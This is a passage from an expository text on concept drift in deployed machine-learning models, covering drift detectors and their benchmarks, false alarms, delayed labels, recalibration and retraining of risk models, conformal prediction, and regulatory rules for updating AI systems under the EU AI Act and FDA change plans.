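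A later survey, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), separates two purposes of monitoring. A bank that wants to keep its filter accurate can use errors as a reasonable, if imperfect, guide. An engineer who watches a water network for faults wants to know about any change, including those that don't affect a model's predictions, and for this the survey recommends comparing the data directly. It defines drift as a statistical dependence between data and time, so a classifier that tells old data from new is a natural test.

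### Alarms that name the kind of drift

The bank could avoid most of the confusion in the card example by tracking the share of each type of payment and the fraud rate within each type. But with many inputs, there are too many types to track separately.

Oda deals with this by training two classifiers to tell old data from new. One gets only the inputs, while the other also gets the labels. If the labels make the task easier, the relation between inputs and labels must have changed. In the notation of information theory, with Z for "old or new",

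I(Z; X,Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X).

The first term on the right measures how much information the inputs give about the period, and the second measures how much the labels add. The second term is zero if P(Y|X) has not changed. For the card example, with equal amounts of old and new data, the two terms are 0.063 and 0 under covariate shift, 0 and 0.024 under concept drift, and 0.004 and 0.011 under label shift. Neither term can exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

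Oda's monitor reports "real" drift if the second term is large enough and "virtual" drift if only the first is. It reports "incomparable" if the first term exceeds 90 percent of its maximum.

Oda tested the monitor ten times on each of four kinds of artificial stream, using 20,000 examples per stream. Two kinds had concept drift halfway through, one had covariate shift and one had no change. The monitor raised no false alarms, missed no changes and always identified the type correctly. It needed 500 to 1,650 examples to detect a change. DDM needed only 21 to 660, but it raised an alarm in 80 percent of the runs without any change. Because there were only 40 runs, the monitor's results are consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 9 percent.

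He also measured whether knowing an alarm's type was useful. On one of the streams with concept drift, a model that never adapted was 60.4 percent accurate, while one retrained after each alarm reached 86.2 percent, whether or not the alarms had a type. Under covariate shift, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4 to 89.6 percent. Knowing the type therefore saved labels in this test but did not improve accuracy.

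The types are less informative outside such clean cases. In a recording from insect sensors with five known changes, Oda's monitor detected a change in both the inputs and their relation to the labels every time. Label shift would count as "real" drift, for which Oda recommends retraining, although re-estimating the overall fraud rate may be enough. After "virtual" drift, a linear model may no longer be the best linear model for the data. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Oda designed both the monitor and the test, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

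WATCH, an earlier monitor that also distinguishes kinds of shift, was much faster on sharp changes in Oda's tests. It detected one type of concept drift within 34 to 51 examples. But after Oda adjusted it to avoid false alarms, it missed three of five drifts of a subtler type. He used his own version of WATCH, so its developers might have gotten better results.

### What the benchmarks measure

Real data rarely come with a record of when drift occurred, which makes detectors hard to compare. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift and then inserted changes at random points, 50 times for each dataset and type of change. They counted an alarm as correct only if it came within a set number of examples after the change. To avoid tuning a detector on the dataset used to test it, they chose its settings on the other six.

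Of the 14 detectors, SEED and STEPD, which both track errors, were the most consistent. ADWIN ranked ahead of DDM for all four types of abrupt change, but not always for gradual change, which was harder for most detectors to detect. ABCD(X), which used only inputs, ranked first on every dataset when the researchers abruptly reordered the input features, but its average rank was 13.1 when they changed the labels of one class instead.

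ABCD(X) did equally badly when one class became rarer. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute this to its inability to observe labels, but this only partly explains the result. The change is a label shift, which normally affects the inputs too, so the inputs probably did change, but too little for the detector to notice.

Khan and Sadaoui tested 15 methods and found that EWMA and EDDM were the most reliable overall among the detectors that monitor errors as a control chart does. But EWMA was among the worst in Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark, and EDDM raised false alarms in all of Oda's runs.

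The likely reason is that Khan and Sadaoui scored the model's predictions after retraining it at each alarm, not the alarms themselves. If retraining is free and does little harm, a detector that constantly raises false alarms can still score well. Cerqueira and colleagues criticize this method because it mixes the detector's quality with the model's ability to adapt. A bank that pays for labels, or has to test every new version of its filter, should give more weight to false alarms.

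Cerqueira and colleagues assume that each label arrives right after the prediction, so these rankings don't show how a detector would perform with late labels. Shuffling also removes the seasons and trends that can cause false alarms in real streams.

### False alarms from repeated checks

A test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm carries that risk on every run. If the bank runs it on fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. Over a year, the bank should expect about 18 false alarms. If real drift happens once a year, nearly all the alarms will be false.

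Testing many inputs also produces more false alarms. With 100 inputs, a daily test of each at the 5 percent level gives about five false alarms a day. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, so each input is tested at the 0.05 percent level. Tan and colleagues include this method in their comparison. It controls false alarms, but each test then requires stronger evidence, so real changes take longer to detect.

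A different approach makes it safe to check as often as one likes. A hypothetical gambler starts with one euro and bets on each new batch of payments that the distribution has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever turning one euro into 20 is at most 5 percent. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm whenever the gambler reaches 20 euros, no matter how many times it has checked. Oda uses one gambler for the inputs and another for the labels, and allows each a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm, so a gambler must reach 40 euros to trigger one.

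On borderline cases, Oda's ordinary repeated tests reached a firm verdict in 63 percent of runs, with those verdicts split about evenly between the two answers. The betting version reached no verdict on these cases, but it takes longer to detect clear changes. Oda puts the extra delay at 20 percent in one part of the paper, while elsewhere giving a delay 1.8 to 2.6 times the usual one.

False alarms also wear people out. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) cites interviews in which engineers complained of "alert fatigue" and of lacking the knowledge to judge when an alarm needed action. The engineer on call often did not help build the model.

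Leest and colleagues give the example of a web shop that predicts which customers will leave. In one case, the shop advertises to young people and its customers become younger, but the model remains valid. In another, a competitor's campaign wins over the shop's young customers and the model becomes wrong. A monitor that only detects changes in the inputs raises an alarm in both cases. Someone in the marketing department could explain either alarm immediately.

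One proposal is to ask experts in advance which events they expect and how each would affect the data. When the inputs drift, software compares the recent data with each scenario and shows the engineer the most likely ones. So far this has been tested only on simulated events, and it can't help with an event that nobody foresaw.

### Waiting for labels

Suppose the bank handles 1,000 payments a day. If labels arrived at once, DDM would have the 160 labelled payments it needs in less than four hours. If each label takes 60 days, the alarm comes after about 60 days and four hours. In that time the filter classifies 60,000 payments and makes about 9,700 mistakes, compared with 4,900 if the bank had switched it off. A detector that needed half as many payments would raise the alarm only two hours sooner.

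The bank would gain far more from faster labels. If investigators phoned the customers behind 100 randomly chosen payments a day, DDM would have its 160 labels in less than two days, and the excess mistakes would fall from about 4,800 to about 130. Whether the calls are worth the cost depends on how expensive the mistakes are and how often fraud patterns change.

Labels that arrive at different speeds can also distort the error rate. Customers may report a fraud within days, while the bank can treat a payment as legitimate only once the time for disputes has passed. If a monitor used labels as they arrived, most of the recent payments with labels would be frauds. It should compare only payments old enough for all their labels to have arrived, although by then the drift may be over, as with a burst of fraud during a holiday.

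If the bank blocks the payments that its filter flags, it never gets labels for them. After the concept drift, its error count would therefore leave out the legitimate payments it blocked, which made up 90 percent of all blocked payments.

### Groups that disappear in the average

Suppose that payments from Portugal are 1 percent of the total, and the filter's error rate on them rises from 10 to 60 percent. The overall error rate rises only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. DDM's alarm level is 8.0 percent, so it would normally raise no alarm. After about 5,000 more payments, the higher error rate would become its new baseline, because the standard deviation s would have shrunk enough to bring the sum p + s to a new minimum.

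A separate monitor for Portugal could raise an alarm if at least five of ten payments were wrong. The chance of an alarm would be 0.16 percent at the old error rate and 83 percent at the new one. But each check would require 1,000 payments to collect ten Portuguese ones, and a bank that monitored 100 countries this way would get a false alarm in about one in seven rounds of checks. The bank therefore has to choose which groups matter enough to monitor. According to Leest and colleagues, engineers monitor accuracy for subgroups partly to make sure a model treats them fairly.

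### Monitoring rules

The simplest monitor for a rule-based system counts how often each rule applies. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, an accidental edit to a lead-test rule removed about 208 alerts a day for 850 days. A daily count would have revealed a loss that large almost immediately.

A slow decline, like that of the thyroid alert, is harder to detect. Suppose an alert normally appears 140 times a week and loses 2 percent of its volume each month. Random variation is about 12 alerts a week, so a comparison with the previous month would not reveal the decline. After a year, the count would be about 110 a week, which is clearly below the original level. The monitor should therefore compare current counts with those from a fixed period as well as a recent one.

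Counts of how often a rule applies have the same limits as other input tests. A rule can apply less often simply because there are fewer such cases, and it can apply just as often after its conclusion has become false, as happened with the spam rule that blocked payslips.

Overrides give some information about errors. If analysts review every payment that the card filter flags, they release about 40 percent at the start and 90 percent after the concept drift. At 1,000 payments a day, the change would be obvious on the first day, long before the chargebacks arrived. But reviewers can be wrong too, and may start dismissing alerts because there are so many. Overrides would not have revealed the missing thyroid alerts, because reviewers can only override alerts that appear.

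Counting how often rules apply can help explain drift in learned models too. Basci, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*, trained an image classifier to recognize men and women but left out all pictures of men with earrings. The classifier was later 89 percent accurate on such pictures, compared with 98 percent on the original kind of data. The researchers extracted approximate rules from the network, some of which classified anybody with earrings as not male. An engineer could find the likely cause of the drift by checking how often each rule's conditions were met. The method explains drift after another tool has detected it and picked out the affected images.

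### Monitoring language models

Language models are harder to monitor because a question can have many acceptable answers and a model may answer the same question differently each time, which leaves no simple error count to feed into DDM. A classifier can still compare old and new questions, but it will also react to harmless changes, such as a new topic in the news.

A common check is to run the same set of test questions every week. Because the questions and expected answers stay the same, this can reveal a change in the model, such as an update by its provider, but not a change in the world. If a tax threshold changes, for example, the test will keep the old answer until somebody revises it. The set needs regular new questions, and experts have to check the answers to the old ones.

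Developers can also have another language model judge samples of real answers. This is faster and cheaper than human review, but if the judge was trained on the same outdated material, it may approve an outdated answer. User ratings also provide information, though unhappy users are more likely to respond to a survey.

### Practice and law

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March 2026 report (AI 800-4) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that none of these problems has a settled solution. For it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with experts from companies, universities and government agencies. They concentrated on generative AI.

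Participants named detecting drift and declining performance as a barrier, along with the lack of reliable correct answers to compare with. They also wanted better ways to set baselines and to decide how large a deviation should trigger a review. It was unclear how often to monitor, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Organizational obstacles included the cost of monitoring, the difficulty of finding qualified staff, and privacy concerns about logs of users' conversations.

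The report by Rao and colleagues records what experts find difficult, not how many organizations monitor their systems or how often they miss drift. Leest and colleagues, citing two interview studies with engineers, say that automatic detection of concept drift is not a main tool in practice and that companies depend heavily on people in on-call rotations.

The European Union's AI Act requires some monitoring of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and must report serious incidents to the authorities. Organizations that use such a system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and inform the provider of risks. The creditworthiness category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it would not cover the bank's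 card filter.

Most companies still have time to prepare for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act does not prescribe a drift test or an alarm level, so providers will have to choose and justify their own.

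## Recalibration, retraining and other repairs

After a drift alarm, the bank has to decide what to change. The repair that takes the least work corrects the probabilities the card filter assigns to payments without changing how it ranks them. Other repairs change the filter itself, give it new information or hand some of its decisions to people.

### Correcting the probabilities

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of the payments that it rates at 60 percent, about 60 percent should turn out to be fraudulent. In the label-shift example, the police raids cut fraud from 7.8 to 1 percent of payments. To recalibrate, the bank multiplies every payment's odds of fraud by the new overall odds divided by the old:

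(0.010 / 0.990) / (0.078 / 0.922) = 0.119.

This lowers a stated 60 percent to 15 percent and a stated 2 percent to 0.24 percent, the true rates after the raids. Since neither is above 50 percent, the bank stops flagging payments, and its error rate falls from 4.5 to 1.0 percent.

This correction requires only one new piece of information, the overall fraud rate, but that rate is hard to estimate precisely when fraud is rare. A random sample of 1,000 payments would contain about 10 frauds, give or take 3, so the corrected figure for foreign payments could easily be anywhere between 11 and 19 percent.

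The multiplication becomes an addition on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), so the bank adds ln 0.119, or −2.13, to every payment's log-odds. Intercept recalibration estimates this constant directly from recent labelled examples. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* describes fitting a logistic regression to the new data with the old model's log-odds as a fixed term, so that only the intercept can change.

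Logistic recalibration also fits a slope:

new log-odds = a + b · old log-odds.

A slope below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. In *Derivation and External Validation of a Risk Index*, a model of severe kidney injury after surgery had a slope of 1.28 and an intercept of 1.12 on new patients. After recalibration, the values were 1.00 and 0.00. Logistic recalibration always produces these values on the data used to fit it, so testing whether the repair lasts requires data from later patients.

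A model that predicts whether couples will have a baby through in vitro fertilization (IVF) shows how much each method can change a model. The table gives some of its coefficients from *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth*. A positive coefficient means a higher chance of a birth.

| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
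| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second treatment cycle, compared with the first | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| Sperm injection, compared with ordinary IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

Fitting a new slope multiplied all the other coefficients by about 0.745, so none of them changed sign. The full refit estimated each coefficient separately. In that refit, sperm injection lost its advantage and male infertility went from a disadvantage to a slight advantage, although chance could explain differences this small.

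Isotonic regression sorts recent cases by predicted probability and fits the closest step function to their outcomes that never decreases, without assuming that the correction follows a formula. Suppose that three groups of equal size, with predicted risks of 10, 20 and 30 percent, have actual fraud rates of 5, 12 and 9 percent. The third rate is lower than the second, so the method merges those two groups and gives both 10.5 percent. Because isotonic regression is more flexible, it needs more data. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* uses Platt scaling, a logistic correction, because it suits small datasets better.

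### When the order of risk changes

In the concept-drift example, the fraud rate changes to 10 percent for foreign payments and 8 percent for domestic ones. Foreign payments are still riskier, so recalibration can repair the filter, but changing only the intercept is not enough. Because the overall fraud rate has risen only from 7.8 to 8.2 percent, intercept recalibration would raise the predicted risk of a foreign payment from 60 to about 62 percent, when the true figure is 10. It would match the overall rate but leave both probabilities wrong. Recalibrating the slope as well, with a = −2.22 and b = 0.057, gives the correct probabilities of 10 and 8 percent. The bank then stops flagging payments, and its error falls from 16.2 to 8.2 percent.

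Now suppose that fraud becomes 4 percent of foreign payments and 8 percent of domestic ones, reversing the order of risk. An adjustment that preserves the old order must still give foreign payments a probability at least as high as domestic ones, so the best it can do is give every payment the average, 7.6 percent, as isotonic regression would. That figure is correct on average but doesn't help analysts choose which payments to check. If they can check 500 payments and follow the old ranking, they will check foreign ones and find about 20 frauds. They would find about 38 by picking payments at random and 40 by using a refitted model.

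Logistic recalibration with a negative slope could produce the right figures here, but only because there are just two types of payment. In a filter with hundreds of inputs, drift usually reverses the order of some payments and leaves the rest alone, while a negative slope reverses the whole ranking. Recalibration also has to give the same new probability to any two payments that had the same old one, even if only one of them has become riskier. According to the medical guidance in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, simple updates are difficult when the effects of the inputs differ between the old and new patients, and researchers may then have to re-estimate those effects one by one.

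### What hospital records show

How often recalibration is enough depends on whether real drift mostly changes the overall level of risk or how cases rank by risk. Hospital records cover enough years to test this. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 to build seven models of a patient's risk of developing kidney injury in hospital, then tested them on admissions from the next nine years.

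All seven models continued to rank patients about as well as before. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, put their AUC at roughly 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration got worse, with all seven overestimating risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent. The overestimate grew over the years for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network.

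If only the overall rate had changed, a stated risk of 20 percent would need correcting to 16.5 percent. But Davis and colleagues also found changes in how the inputs related to kidney injury, and the models diverged when these occurred. The details of a method also affect how much it drifts. In Davis (2017), *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as a random forest.

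EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues summarize its record on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the predicted death rate rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent, while the actual rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. Surgeons may have become more willing to operate on frail patients as care improved, which would explain both changes. The model's AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

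Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared repairs directly. They built a model to predict death within a year of a lung transplant, using data from 2,853 American patients who had transplants between 2007 and 2009, and updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015. There were on average 456 patients and 60 deaths per quarter. In the table, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

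| Update each quarter | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 |
| Refit on the newest quarter | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 |
| Refit on the latest eight quarters | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.761 |

Refitting on a single quarter meant estimating 15 parameters from about 60 deaths, and the refitted model did no better than the unchanged one. With two years of data, refitting only matched recalibration. The test conditions were more favorable to all the updates than real use would be, because each updated model was applied immediately to the next quarter's patients, before anyone could have known which of the previous quarter's patients would survive the year.

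In a newer study, *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) varied the number of labels. They fitted a score to a 2015 survey of American school students. The score uses 14 answers to estimate whether a student has attempted suicide in the past year. They then applied it unchanged to four later surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated risk in three of the four surveys. In 2017, for instance, students reported 82.5 percent as many attempts as the score predicted.

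With 250 new labels, about 19 to 27 of which were attempts, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04, and intercept recalibration beat refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000 labels, intercept recalibration met the team's own standard for good calibration in 76 to 88 percent of repetitions, while refitting met it in 22 to 70 percent. With 2,000 labels, intercept recalibration met the standard in at least 92 percent of repetitions.

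A more recent model was not necessarily better. A model fitted to the 2021 survey overestimated risk in 2023 about as much as the 2015 score did. The 2015 score was already accurate in 2021, and updating it on small samples mainly added random error. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports a similar result from a simulation, in which updated models were less well calibrated than the untouched one while the event rate was constant. Ma and colleagues also cite a study of about 13.1 million later patient visits in which redeveloping the model every year brought no consistent advantage.

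These results favour recalibration partly because the ranking of cases by risk remained sound in all of them. They provide little evidence about card fraud, where thieves deliberately change which payments are risky. In the school data, some of the apparent drift may come from changes in who answered and how, because the response rate fell from 60 percent in 2015 to 35 percent in 2023 and students switched from paper to tablets.

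### Repairs that use no new labels

Importance weighting refits a model to old labelled data but counts each example according to how common its input has become:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

Under the covariate shift, foreign payments rose from 10 to 40 percent of the total, so each old foreign payment gets a weight of 4 and each old domestic one a weight of two thirds. When there are many inputs, developers can get the weights from a classifier that distinguishes new data from old. If it was trained on equal amounts of both and gives a payment an 80 percent chance of being new, the payment's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

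Reweighting assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed and that the old data cover the new inputs. If the first assumption fails, reweighting can ruin a good rule, as in the earlier example of payments above €90. Uneven weights also make the estimates less precise. A common measure of the remaining information is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 10,000 old card payments with the weights above, it is 5,000.

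The loss can be much worse. Suppose the engineer who fitted a straight line to braking distances had made 1,000 tests, only 10 of them at motorway speeds. If all the traffic is now on the motorway, the other 990 get a weight of zero. The new line would be in the right place but based on only 10 tests. An engineer with a quadratic formula should not use weights, since all 1,000 tests help to locate the same curve. Estimated weights can also be unstable. When Oda ran his own version of the monitor WATCH, which relies on them, it raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every threshold he tried.

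One form of test-time adaptation shifts and rescales new inputs to match the average and spread of the training data. In the factory example, this would help if the sensor read too high but do harm if faulty parts had become more common. Another form adjusts the model's weights to make its answers more confident, on the assumption that the answer it rates most likely is usually right. After the concept drift, the card filter would still rate foreign payments at 60 percent, and this method would push that figure towards 100 percent even though the true rate is 10 percent. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, likewise consider such methods useful for covariate shift but potentially unstable when the meaning of the data changes.

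### When to retrain

Retraining can reverse the order of risk, so it can deal with changes that recalibration cannot. The bank still has to choose how often to do it. In an invented case, drift is steady, and t days after retraining the filter makes t extra mistakes a day. Each retraining costs as much as 1,800 mistakes. If the bank retrains every T days, the average daily cost is

T/2 + 1,800/T,

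which is lowest at T = 60. If retraining became four times as expensive, the best interval would only double.

Late labels have a larger effect. If they take 60 days to arrive, even a freshly retrained filter starts out making 60 extra mistakes a day. These mistakes double the total cost, and retraining more often doesn't reduce them.

Updating a model on a fixed schedule suits steady drift, but abrupt changes rarely coincide with a scheduled update. Davis and colleagues recommend updating when performance declines rapidly as well as at regular intervals. The first retraining after an alarm may not be enough, because the window of recent data can still include data from before the change. On one of the streams in Oda's tests, accuracy was 84.6 percent with a single retraining timed to the known change, and 86.2 percent when further alarms could trigger more retraining.

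The bank could also check on a schedule and update only if a statistical test justifies it. Schnellinger and colleagues tested such a procedure, which chooses between no update, recalibration and refitting. On quarterly data it made 12 updates instead of 24, but five of the 12 were full refits, and the procedure's Brier score of 0.116 was worse than that of plain recalibration.

### Current facts and human judgment

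Developers can often correct a language model's outdated answers without changing its weights by putting current documents in the prompt. In a sense, this turns concept drift into covariate shift. The right answer to "How much tax do I owe?" changes when the law does, but if the prompt also includes the text of the law in force, a new law changes the input instead of the right answer to the same input. Programmers of rule-based systems do something similar when they keep tax rates in a table that clerks can edit.

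Retrieval works as a repair only if somebody keeps the documents current, the search finds the relevant one, and the model follows that document where it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Retrieval supplies facts rather than skills, so a model that cannot apply a complicated tax rule may still fail when given its text.

People can also take over the cases in which a model is least confident. Suppose the bank sends analysts every payment on which the card filter is less than 90 percent confident. At the start, these are the foreign payments, so the analysts see 600 of the 780 frauds in every 10,000 payments. Under covariate shift, they have four times as many payments to check. After the concept drift, their workload is unchanged, but they see only 100 of 820 frauds because the filter still passes domestic payments with 98 percent confidence.

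### Answer sets that adjust themselves

A model can give a range of answers instead of handing a case over. Conformal prediction sets the width of the range from past errors. In the engineer's low-speed tests, 90 percent of braking distances lay within 1.8 metres of the straight line. A range of 1.8 metres either side of the line should therefore contain the true distance 90 percent of the time, as long as new cases come from the same distribution. On the motorway, the range never contains the true distance, because the line's predictions are always more than 2.5 metres too short.

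In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which corrects the width after every answer:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t).

Here α is the share of misses that the user accepts, say 0.1, and α_t is the target share for the next range. The value of err_t is 1 if the last range missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which widens the next range. Each hit raises α_t by 0.001, which narrows the next range slightly.

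If α_t falls below 0, the range includes every possible answer and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the range is empty and has to miss. So α_t can never leave the interval from −γ to 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T answers, starting from α₁ = 0.1, then gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (0.9 + γ) / (γT).

After 10,000 answers, the share of misses is within 0.9 percentage points of the target, however the data have changed.

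This guarantee needs no assumption about drift, but it doesn't restrict how wide the ranges are, so the method is still subject to the limits on learning from changing data. A program that ignores the data could meet the same target by answering "any distance" nine times out of ten and giving an empty range the tenth time.

Something similar happens if the engineer moves to the motorway and keeps using the errors from the old tests. None of those errors was larger than 2.5 metres, so any range based on them is too narrow. After 12 misses in a row, α_t is below 0 and the method gives an unlimited range. From then on, about nine ranges in ten are unlimited and the rest miss the true distance. If the engineer uses recent errors instead, the margin settles at about 28 metres. At 20 metres per second, the range then runs from below zero to about 46 metres. A line refitted to motorway tests would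 need a margin of only 1.8 metres either way.

The method is still useful as a safeguard, since a user who sees the ranges widen can tell that the model needs repair. But it needs the true answer soon after each prediction, and it guarantees the miss rate only as a long-run average, so the misses may all fall on the same group of cases.

### How repairs go wrong

An update can outlast the disturbance that prompted it. Suppose a large theft of card numbers pushes fraud to 20 percent of payments for a week, and the bank recalibrates its model for the new rate. The stated risk of a foreign payment rises to 82 percent and that of a domestic one to 5.7 percent. If analysts review everything above 5 percent, they must now review every payment, even after the week ends, until somebody recalibrates again. Keeping the previous version ready makes it easy to switch back.

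Labels that the system has influenced cause a problem that is harder to fix. If the bank blocks foreign payments and records them all as fraud, each retraining reinforces the old rule. One remedy is to let a random 2 percent of flagged payments through and count each of them 50 times in retraining. Out of 1,000 flagged payments, 20 would go through. At the old fraud rate, about 12 of those would be fraudulent, and the bank would have to accept those losses to get the information. After the concept drift, only about 2 would be fraudulent, and the bank would soon notice the difference.

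A medical prediction model can distort its own labels when doctors act on its predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors prevent a predicted event, nobody observes what would have happened without their intervention. For example, if the model prompts treatment that halves a 40 percent risk, recalibrating on the treated patients' records would lower the predicted risk to 20 percent. If doctors then stopped treating such patients, their actual risk would return to 40 percent.

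Late labels can also cause problems for developers who add artificial examples of a rare class such as fraud, usually by blending recorded cases into new ones. Awad and Sengar point out that if the latest frauds have no labels yet, the artificial ones reproduce older fraud patterns. They compared 15 classifiers, some with this technique and some without. On drifting streams, updating earlier predictions as labels arrived for other cases recovered accuracy lost to the delay. Artificial examples added a detectable benefit in only one of the real-data settings.

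Retraining can make a model fail on cases it used to get right, even if it retains most of what it learned before. If accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent, the 8 percent of cases that the new model gets wrong may all be ones that the old model got right. The higher average does not help users who relied on those answers, so developers need to compare the two versions case by case.

Finally, thieves can tamper with the data used for retraining. Initially, 600 of every 1,000 foreign payments are fraudulent. If thieves add slightly more than 200 harmless foreign payments, the fraudulent share drops below half, and a filter retrained on this data passes all foreign payments. The bank can limit how far one update may move the filter, or test each version on older cases that it trusts. Both precautions also slow the bank's response to genuine drift.

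### Choosing a repair under a budget

Lamaakal and colleagues try to automate the choice among these repairs. Their controller, Drift2Act, takes a random sample of recent cases, gets labels for them and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate:

upper limit = error rate in the sample + margin.

If the limit is below a threshold chosen in advance, the controller may use a minor repair, such as recalibration or test-time adaptation. If it is above, the system stops answering alone and passes cases to people, while the controller requests more labels, returns to an earlier version or retrains. The controller has a fixed budget for labels and must wait a set time between retrainings.

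The result of a check depends heavily on sample size. For a single check with 95 percent confidence, a standard margin to add to the sample's error rate is √(ln 20 / 2n), where n is the number of labels. Suppose the bank tolerates an error rate of 10 percent and finds 5.8 percent in its sample. With 100 labels, the upper limit is 18.0 percent, so the filter's cases must be handed over. With 1,000 labels, it is 9.7 percent, and the filter can stay in use. Drift2Act needs a wider margin because it checks repeatedly.

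The researchers report almost no safety violations on two image datasets and one synthetic data stream. This is partly due to the design, since a system that hands its cases to people whenever it cannot show that it is safe will seldom break the limit. The amount of work it leaves for people is just as important. The controller also infers the type of drift from signals that mostly need no labels, and it is trained to do this on artificial drift. As earlier examples showed, such signals can miss concept drift completely. The random labelled sample makes up for this if the labels arrive quickly. If fraud labels take 60 days, the controller would be checking the error rate from two months ago.

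### Updating approved medical devices

For medical devices, whether a manufacturer can repair a model also depends on the regulator, because approval applies to a particular version. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek approval for changes in advance by submitting a plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their effects. If the agency accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without new submissions. The guidance covers the three main routes to market, known as 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval.

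A hypothetical plan for a kidney injury model might allow the manufacturer to refit the intercept every year, using data from at least 2,000 recent patients. The manufacturer could release the new version only if it was well calibrated on a separate group of patients and still detected as many injuries as before. A plan like this can set the number of labels, the test and the grounds for refusing an update before anyone is under pressure to release one.

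An authorized change plan suits drift that the manufacturer can foresee. According to Healthcare Dive, changes must follow the plan and stay within the device's intended use. For example, if a new drug reversed which patients were at higher risk, a plan that allowed only a new intercept would not let the manufacturer refit the model.
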